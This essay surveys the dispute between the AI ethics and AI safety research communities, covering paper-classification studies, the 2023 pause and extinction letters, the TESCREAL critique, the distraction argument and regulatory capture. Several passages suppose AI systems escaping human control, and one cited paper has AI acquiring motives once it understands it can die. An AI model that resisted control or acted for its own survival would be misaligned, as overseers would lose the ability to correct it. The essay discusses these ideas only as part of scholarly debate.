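Co-authorship is weak evidence of what researchers think of people they don't write with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined those attitudes in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by classifying 3,555 papers. About half came from FAccT and AIES, and included everything the two conferences had published since 2018. The rest came from their earlier review of AI safety research, to which they added papers and preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers.

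GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it brings the two fields' ideas into one framework). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination. They left out 19 papers because they had no full text for them.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
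|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scoring includes any paper that doesn't discuss them. An engineer who tests whether an image classifier works in fog, for example, has no reason to mention discrimination. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. This is good evidence that most researchers concentrate on their own work, but only weak evidence that they deliberately avoid each other.

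Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (26 papers against 6). One ethics paper's objection was that fears of losing control assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. "Radical confrontation" is a harsh name for such a substantive objection. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them, but they also did more of the work of connecting the two fields. The kind of paper each field publishes may explain part of the difference, since FAccT and AIES welcome critical essays and much of the safety sample is engineering.

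Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 272 papers: the 172 it had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The initial figures better indicate whether an independent reader would sort the papers the same way.

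A sample of 100 is also small for a group of 3,373. If the model had mislabelled 2 per cent of those papers as disengaged, it would have missed 67 papers, more than the whole bridging group, so the counts for the rare modes are rough. The finding that confrontation is rare is more reliable, because even if there were three times as many confrontational papers, they would make up less than 3 per cent of the total.

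### Where the conflict takes place

Even so, the quarrel has a reputation for bitterness. In a 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on AI safety, said that the two communities despised each other. Most of the open conflict takes place in open letters, newspapers, staged debates, podcasts and social media, which neither study covered.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that more than 30,000 people signed it, and that a group of ethics researchers criticised it for focusing on speculative risks and neglecting harms that AI companies were already causing. Bristow and colleagues found the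 subject so sensitive that they withheld several references to protect individuals and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts.

At a public debate in Toronto that June, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark on whether AI poses an existential risk. Organisers of such a debate need two opposing sides. On social media, no reviewer asks writers to take out insults.

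Häggström (2024), a mathematician whose work is mostly on the safety side, looked through this kind of material in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Häggström expected to find each community telling the other to step back, but such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", which matches the count of confrontational papers.

According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain instead that safety researchers disregard their expertise and have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues". People who think a field is unimportant seldom write against it, so a count of attacks would miss this kind of contempt. The asymmetry is probably real, but it is weak evidence about which community treats the other worse.

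### What they could work on together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same problems in both sets of papers, including how to explain a model's output, where its training data came from and how to prevent misuse. Both fields have also independently concluded that an AI test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

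Safety and ethics researchers engage with each other most directly over human values, where they both cooperate and clash. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Some researchers think these methods can serve an ethical purpose, while others doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine. Moral reasoning came up in about 31 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, but in only 10 per cent of the disengaged papers.

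Technical work on making models robust shows the reverse pattern, appearing in a fifth of the disengaged papers and in none of the 91 that bridge or confront. This is a missed opportunity, because one field's safeguard can cause the other field's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias them against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. A second model identified some of these patterns in the papers, and nobody independently checked its results, so those patterns are better treated as suggestions for research than as measurements.

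If the problems overlap this much, subject matter alone can't explain why researchers stay apart. Differences in training may be part of the reason. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that those with a technical focus collaborated less across disciplines and tended to put less value on research with human subjects. They recruited mainly through an association that aims to bring the two fields together, so researchers elsewhere may well be further apart.

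Money is another obstacle to collaboration. The blogger bradleclerc imagines a researcher who wants to study how a model encodes racial bias, using the safety community's tools for examining a model's internal workings. Racial justice isn't on the main safety funder's list of topics, and the foundations that support ethics have no category for work on a model's internal workings. bradleclerc argues that criticizing the other side also helps each community raise money, so the criticism persists even though the critics are sincere. The argument is plausible, but it rests on comparing funders' published priorities. Records of the joint proposals they had rejected would be much better evidence.

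### Proposals for cooperation

Roytburg and Miller make the most ambitious proposal. They want to merge safety and ethics into one discipline, with joint conference tracks, mixed review panels and shared benchmarks. One benchmark would require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its restrictions) and to treat different groups fairly. In Abbott's terms, the merged group would hold full jurisdiction over AI's harms, and the present dispute would become a disagreement within that discipline.

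Roytburg and Miller also suggest that ethics researchers use safety's interpretability tools, which reveal parts of a model's internal workings, to carry out deeper audits. On its own, this would give safety researchers an intellectual jurisdiction, meaning control of the knowledge. To offset this, Roytburg and Miller propose that safety researchers use ethics researchers' methods for involving the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

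Bristow and colleagues argue that "ethics" and "safety" are stereotypes rather than two camps that could merge. In their view, people's opinions vary separately on many questions, such as how fast AI is improving, whether AI companies threaten democracy and how risky open models are. Advocates of open source, security professionals and people outside the rich countries fit neither stereotype. Sorting everyone into two groups makes it easier for each to caricature the other, and could turn AI risk into a partisan issue. The large mixed group in Roytburg and Miller's network is roughly what we would expect if Bristow and colleagues are right, although the keywords used in that study make it weak evidence.

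Proposed remedies include publicly acknowledging points of agreement with the other side, testing disputed claims, and making separate departments of one institution responsible for different harms. Dividing the work this way would let people cooperate without first agreeing on what matters most. However, it would work only if somebody also decided how to divide the budget, and that decision would reopen the argument about what matters most.

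Bristow and colleagues identify one disagreement behind many of the others. People in safety generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, whereas people in ethics generally consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. If Bristow and colleagues are right, evidence about what AI agents can do will help the communities work together more than civility and joint conferences will.

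The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the main attempt to create an institution for cooperation between the communities. According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, the idea grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. A steering committee led by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for work on controlling AI, began meeting in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. Its council includes Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethics team with Gebru. Mitchell and another council member, Sasha Luccioni, work at Hugging Face, so the open-source community has at least an indirect link to the association.

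More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the association's second conference in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The association published Roytburg and Miller's study in its proceedings that July, even though they had pointed out that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Separate tracks again divide the work between the two communities, although they share a council.

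It is less clear whether the two sides have equal standing. Russell, the association's president, comes from the safety side, and so does at least one large donor. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a $1.85 million grant for general support, and the institute's 2026 notice under the same title lists another $1.95 million. The grants give ethics researchers who distrust the institute, which published the pause letter, a reason to hesitate before joining, though they don't show that the institute influences what the association says.

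Some joint efforts require less of their members. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published a declaration on AI that lists Russell alongside Alondra Nelson and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for international limits on AI. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* reports that they warned of engineered pandemics as well as mass unemployment, disinformation and the manipulation of children. Members of both communities later opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws.

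A month after the call for international limits, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building such AI and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. The statement mentioned the loss of freedoms, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

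The statement brought together an unusually wide political coalition but did less to reconcile AI researchers. The signatories who got the most news coverage came from computer science, politics and entertainment, and few came from AI ethics. An ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch has a reason not to sign, since calling for a ban implies that companies might build it. The statement also doesn't fit any of Abbott's settlements, because it calls for governments to forbid a kind of work and doesn't address who should handle the AI that companies already sell.

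### The case for staying separate

Häggström regards the two communities as natural allies because both want caution, while "accelerationists" want companies to build AI as fast as possible. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that companies didn't know how to control their AI. Until they did, Alexander wrote, neither people who wanted less racist AI nor people who feared being killed by it would get what they wanted.

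The argument works for harms that a company would prevent if it knew how, but not for harms that come from a company doing what it intends. If an employer uses AI to monitor its staff constantly, better control of the model makes the monitoring more effective. Häggström reports a further objection from Torres, the former effective altruist. Many safety researchers share the accelerationists' hope for superintelligence, so Torres expects them to change sides once they believe it can be controlled. That prediction may be wrong about many of them, and it wouldn't rule out an alliance on a particular bill, but it is a reason for the communities not to merge permanently.

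Even people who agree on the facts may want different things. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming for the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations. They describe the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving extra weight to those who are worst off. Suppose a government can pay either to reduce a tiny risk of a catastrophe that would strike everyone or to repair a welfare system that wrongly accuses poor families of fraud. Two officials who accept the same probabilities could still choose differently. A merged field would have to pick one answer or leave the choice to whoever controlled the money.

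Separation also has advantages for research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but warn that a forced synthesis could dilute lines of inquiry that are better pursued independently. The shared criticism of AI testing, for example, is more convincing because two groups with different methods and funders arrived at it. But separation also means that each field may take years to rediscover what the other already knows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore propose that the fields share problems, which would preserve a division of labour while increasing contact between them. They leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should ever merge.

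Another worry about working together is that one community would absorb or subordinate the other. The blogger bradleclerc describes the ethics researchers' suspicion as "your work only counts if it looks like our work." Ethics researchers who joined a safety institute might get to run its bias tests while others decided which models it examined. Safety researchers have a similar fear. Yudkowsky, for example, objected that a broader definition of AI safety would draw attention away from work on extinction. As one remedy, bradleclerc suggests giving ethics researchers their own technical tools, so that they can examine models without relying on safety researchers or AI companies.

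If the communities stay apart, the most likely settlement is that they serve different clients (client differentiation). Ethics researchers would mostly advise civil rights agencies, trade unions and consumer regulators, and safety researchers would mostly advise AI companies and security officials. Each group could then keep its own standards of evidence. The arrangement becomes unstable when both groups have to advise the same client, such as a government office that decides whether a company may release a model.

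## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ethics researchers who distance themselves from AI safety often say they do so because talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from people whom AI already harms. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early version of this distraction argument in *Nature* in 2016. It became a public quarrel in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

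### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs didn't agree quickly. It asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and take over every job, and whether anyone should develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us. It also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

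The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Google had told Gebru to withdraw, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru's co-author Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter's use of the paper, and in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* she called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

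On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter in full in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They complained that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, such as exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed this focus to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They also argued that describing software as a mind shifts blame away from the people who build it. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also wanted gig workers, artists and migrants under automated border surveillance to have a say.

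The letter did address some present harms, so "none" was too strong. It mentioned propaganda, and Gebru and colleagues welcomed its call for watermarks. It also said that decisions about AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". But it did not mention discrimination, the workers who filter models' outputs, or the artists whose work companies use for training, though the ethics community had spent years documenting these harms.

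The Future of Life Institute answered the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and denied that people had to choose between addressing these problems and future ones. It cited its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. That October, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published a joint letter on present harms and emerging threats.

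Meanwhile the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, gives the full text, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told reporters that misinformation and malicious use needed attention too, but the statement includes nothing about present harms from AI.

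The extinction statement also names no remedy and nobody responsible. The pause letter had asked the leading companies to stop what they were doing, but their leaders could sign the extinction statement without changing anything. Critics now also asked why companies would advertise the danger of their own products. In June a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* later answered the editorial at length.

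### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2024 Gebru and Torres tried to explain why so many people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match humans at almost any mental task, as the natural goal of AI research. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the goal to a set of ideas they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

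Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists, who are hard to tell apart, hope that people or new kinds of minds will settle space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence within decades. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky, which tries to reason better. In Truthdig's recording of the event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres explained that they began using the acronym TESCREAL because people such as Bostrom had ties to several of these movements, and listing them for every name had become unmanageable.

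Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) sets out in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve a population by controlling who had children, sometimes through forced sterilisation. Second-wave eugenicists, beginning in the later twentieth century, looked to genetic engineering and parents' own choices. The biologist Julian Huxley is a link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that racist and ableist attitudes survive in the effort to build AGI, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

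Ancestry of this kind could be evidence about the values of the people building AGI, but it is not evidence about whether a very capable machine could escape human control.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, they contrast AGI with systems built for a specific purpose. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is supposed to do, but they can't properly test whether AGI is safe because nobody has defined what AGI is supposed to do. A safety researcher could accept this argument and conclude that companies shouldn't build AGI yet.

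In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share such assumptions as if they shared an ideology. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space.

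Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths, but Brennan finds little sign that anyone acts on such calculations. People who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and close, in which case concern for people alive today is reason enough to worry. On this account the dispute is about facts, because whether people put AI risk ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years.

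That goes slightly too far, since a longtermist would still care about a one-in-a-million risk that most people would ignore. But it describes the main disagreement better than the history of eugenics does. It also helps explain why Torres, by Brennan's account, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That position is close to Yudkowsky's, though probably neither of them would welcome the similarity.

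Globaia's online guide to the paper points out that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. This partly answers the complaint about lumping people together. It also makes the label less useful, because we then can't infer much about what someone believes from the fact that they work in AI safety.

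### The argument step by step

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they seldom spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
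- It lets companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise.

Swoboda and his co-authors doubt both. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the alarm. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs are real. A company that fears extinction may see little point in spending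 its safety budget on removing biased text from its training data.

Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a main target of the distraction argument. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but its test for critics is demanding, since their argument needs only one of the four effects, provided that effect diverts something scarce. The ChatGPT explanation is also no better tested than the one it replaces.

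The reconstruction also includes little about researchers' careers or charitable grants, where a shortage would hurt the ethics community most. The distraction argument is easier to test if we consider public attention, money and talent, legislative time, and companies' motives separately.

### Public attention

In the psychological version of the distraction argument, people have a limited capacity for worry, and a frightening story about extinction uses it up. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

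Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening texts, one group about catastrophe from AI, one about immediate harms, and one about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

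The table gives the effect of reading about catastrophe, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
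| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Any changes in concern about immediate harms were mostly increases. Only one estimate looks like distraction, a fall of 0.42 in how much participants thought immediate harms would matter. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

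The abstract states that the narratives raised fears of catastrophe without reducing worry about immediate harms. The results section more cautiously reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The cautious wording is better, but the experiments are still strong evidence against the idea that alarming readers about one risk makes them worry less about another.

These experiments can't settle what happens to attention over years, because each participant read a few headlines once and answered straight away. Participants could also rate both dangers ten out of ten, whereas an editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with four weeks of hearings has to divide limited resources between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open who sets institutions' agendas and where funding, expertise and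 regulators' attention go. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

The other data on public attention are thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown while fear of extinction spread. But interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, so the share of attention that went to present harms would be a better measure. On the other side, Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often matches existential-risk themes. A count of articles on each subject before and after May 2023 would show whether coverage of extinction replaced stories about discrimination or was added to them.

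### Money and talent

Grunewald also found that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding, which rules out a collapse. But the argument is about how much they would have received if donors had never heard of existential risk, and this finding doesn't show that.

The answer depends on what donors would otherwise have done with their money. According to Brennan, large effective altruist funders support both causes that help people now and causes that mostly help future people. If such a donor lost interest in AI risk, the money might well go to malaria nets or pandemic prevention rather than to audits of hiring software. A university or government research council, however, may have one budget for "responsible AI" that both communities apply to. Distraction is most plausible there, and researchers could check the records of those grant rounds to see whether ethics proposals lost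 to safety ones.

The $205 million that Coefficient Giving has put into its work on advanced AI since January 2024 is less than one per cent of the $25.2 billion that generative AI companies raised in a single year. Investors would never have given that money to ethics researchers, but a critic who wants to know why so few people study AI's harms should probably look first at how much the companies can pay people to build it.

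Talent is harder to share than money, because a doctoral student writes only one thesis. A week after the *Nature* editorial, the *Washington Post* ran an article on how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". That article and the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues both show that the safety community recruits well. To show that this recruitment draws students away from work on present harms, somebody would have to ask them what they would have done instead. Some would have studied fairness, but others would have worked on search engines or trading algorithms.

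### Legislative time

Politicians heard the warnings about extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after the Center for AI Safety published it. The British government focused its AI Safety Summit that November largely on the same fear.

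Politicians have also taken up the distraction argument. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, though it added that nobody could rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the committee with some sympathy but doubts that focusing on immediate harms is enough, because rich countries' lists of those harms leave out much of what AI does to people in the global South.

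Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the claim that politicians stopped addressing present harms, but they don't show how much more a legislature would have done about discrimination with the staff and hearings it devoted to catastrophic risk. Hearing schedules, witness lists and the drafting history of bills would be better evidence, especially if they covered several years before and after 2023.

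One example from Bareis and colleagues counts against their argument. They argue that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Andreessen regards that agenda as a deadly obstacle to progress, so his access to the White House is more likely to have pushed it out.

### Company motive

Gebru's recent statements focus mainly on AI executives' motives. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 2026), she accuses Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as "superpowerful". She thinks they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

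Timnit Gebru went further in November on the podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than climate change, he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human and AI could. She thinks such warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the latest round of warnings to defence contracts and to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

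Musk's conduct fits this reading, since he signed the pause letter and runs an AI company. The Future of Life Institute fits it badly. In its 2023 letter, the institute asked for liability for harm caused by AI, which Gebru says the companies want to escape, and the ban on superintelligence it later called for would apply to every company. Gebru also said that the companies were now using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. If warnings of doom can explain both selling shares and not selling them, neither outcome is evidence about why the companies issue the warnings.

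Other critics make a weaker, more defensible claim. TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* describes her view that talk of the end of the world helps the companies, "if perversely", whether or not they intend it. The political scientist David Karpf thinks most people who give the warnings mean them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he responds to Jacob Coxon, who had just left a well-paid job at Anthropic to sound the alarm. Karpf considers such people sincere ideologues whose warnings produce another round of hype as a by-product.

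Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in dangerous industries usually play risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI company might gain from telling customers that its product is powerful, whereas a cigarette company gains nothing from it. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. They take this as a sign that OpenAI would like less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could easily emphasize a distant danger in public and keep quiet about a specific one in its own product.

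Better evidence would come from internal documents, or from comparing what a company says about extinction in public with what its lobbyists ask for in private. If investors reliably paid more after a frightening speech, that would also support the theory that talk of extinction is marketing, though the speaker might still be sincere.

### The counter-charge

Safety researchers can reply that if attention is scarce, work on biased software also draws it away from extinction. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at five per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting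 future generations. If the estimate is fifty times too high, the figure is still eight million.

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate it uses, and Bareis and colleagues doubt that such estimates have much support. They searched two large databases of academic research in September 2024 and found 188 different publications on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They narrowed these to the 81 that dealt mainly with the subject, and at least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They looked for the tacit assumptions a writer has to make before a scenario of runaway AI seems plausible.

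Many of the papers treat intelligence as a contest between humans and machines, with the Turing test or a board game as the model. In others, the danger depends on machines becoming conscious. According to one, AI will acquire motives once it understands that it can die. Few discuss who would own the data centres, supply the electricity or let the system run. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is embedded in companies and infrastructure now, since any future AI would have to emerge from those conditions.

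This is a fair criticism of the papers Bareis and colleagues read, but the main arguments for existential risk come from elsewhere. Bostrom's paperclip machine needs a goal and enough ability to pursue it, but not consciousness. Much of the field's technical work appears at conferences and on forums, which the review would largely have missed because it was limited to articles in the two databases. Bareis and colleagues had hoped that the databases would guarantee careful argument, but judging by what they found, they did not.

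The other half of the counter-charge is that ethics researchers underrate what AI can do. TIME summarises *Stochastic Parrots* as arguing that systems like ChatGPT are little more than "high-powered autocomplete tools", and in November 2026 Gebru was still comparing belief in superintelligence to a zombie infection. The autocomplete description has proved a poor forecast of ability. Companies now sell models far stronger than GPT-4, the pause letter's proposed limit, and these can do programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day. This doesn't prove that a model will escape control, but it does make "imaginary" a poor description of powerful systems.

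Much of the ethics case still holds after this correction. A more capable model can still discriminate, and its builders should still be accountable for what it does. If anything, employers and police forces will rely on it more. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on capabilities. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she objects to waiting to act until the threat includes "the most privileged person in the entire world". She says waiting implies that harm to low-wage workers, Black people and disabled people doesn't matter until it reaches that person. Her argument counts against anyone who would postpone action on present harms, but it has less force against those who want to act on both present and future harms, as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety said they did.

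Some present harms could also contribute to extinction risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI systems already in use could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. For example, a recommendation algorithm that spreads false medical advice does harm now, and in a severe enough pandemic it could also undermine the public trust a government needs. They call their paper a first step and do not estimate the size of these effects. The pause letter cited the paper in the same footnote as *Stochastic Parrots*.

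## Is AI safety a route to regulatory capture?

Investors, open-source developers and free-market economists suspect that the largest AI companies welcome safety rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. These critics more often object to who profits from the rules that warnings of extinction encourage than to what the warnings take away from other causes, which is the concern of the distraction argument.

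### What capture and rent seeking mean

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to launch since 1938.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. A few large companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they organise and lobby for it. The public may lose more in total, but no single customer loses enough to fight back. Dickinson therefore expects the big technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rather leave AI to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract.

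A rent is income beyond what a competitive market would pay, and rent seeking is the effort to get it through political favour. Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that people spend money trying to obtain rents. If a licence is worth $100 million, the companies competing for it may together spend nearly that much on lobbying, and society gets nothing for the money. Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent seeking" in 1974, in a study of import licences and similar controls. She estimated that the rents at stake in India came to about 7 per cent of national income.

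Regulatory capture is rent seeking that succeeds. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. A rule that a company likes is not capture if the public also gains from it. The definition also covers cases where companies weaken or prevent a rule, which Stigler's followers tended to overlook.

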